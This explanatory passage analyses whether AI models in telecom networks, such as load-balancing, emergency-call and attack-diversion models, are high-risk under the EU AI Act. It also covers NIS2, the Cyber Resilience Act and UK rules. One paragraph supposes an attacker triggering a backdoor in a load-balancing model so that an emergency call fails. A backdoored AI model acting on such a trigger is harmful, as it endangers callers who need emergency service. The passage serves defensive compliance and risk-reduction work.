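| Purpose of the model | Probably high-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Even out the load between cells | No, unless its failure endangers people | It optimises performance |
| Keep emergency calls connected when equipment fails | Yes | It reduces a risk to people |
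| Divert attack traffic | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

The load-balancing model is the hardest to classify. Suppose an attacker triggers a backdoor, the model sends every phone to one cell, and an emergency call fails. The malfunction has endangered someone, so the model seems to meet the second condition for a safety component. But recital 55 describes safety components as parts that protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function. A model that the network cannot run without would not fit this description, although its failure could do the most harm. An operator should not rely on recital 55 alone, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

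An operator can reduce legal and practical risk by limiting what the model can do. If ordinary software reserves capacity for emergency calls and rejects any plan that would overload a cell, a faulty model is much less likely to endanger anyone. The provider should record this analysis and test the limits with a deliberately faulty model.

If the model is high-risk, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027. The provider is the vendor if it sells the system under its name, or the operator if it builds the model for its own network. The Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but a provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment and register the system. Steering live traffic seems too consequential to qualify.

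The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a vendor that sells the rerouting software, but generally not to an operator that writes software only for itself. The Radio Equipment Directive covers radio equipment, not software in the network core. The EU's NIS2 Directive, through national law, requires operators to manage the security risks of their networks and report significant incidents, regardless of how the AI Act classifies the model. A poisoned model that disrupts service could therefore trigger a reporting duty even if Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply.

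### The UK's code

The UK's code of practice on AI cyber security is voluntary, so it binds a company only through a contract or another commitment. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer connected devices since April 2024. It bans universal default passwords and requires companies to publish how to report vulnerabilities and how long they will provide security updates. A connected camera sold to UK consumers must meet these rules, but they do not require its person-detection model to withstand attacks.
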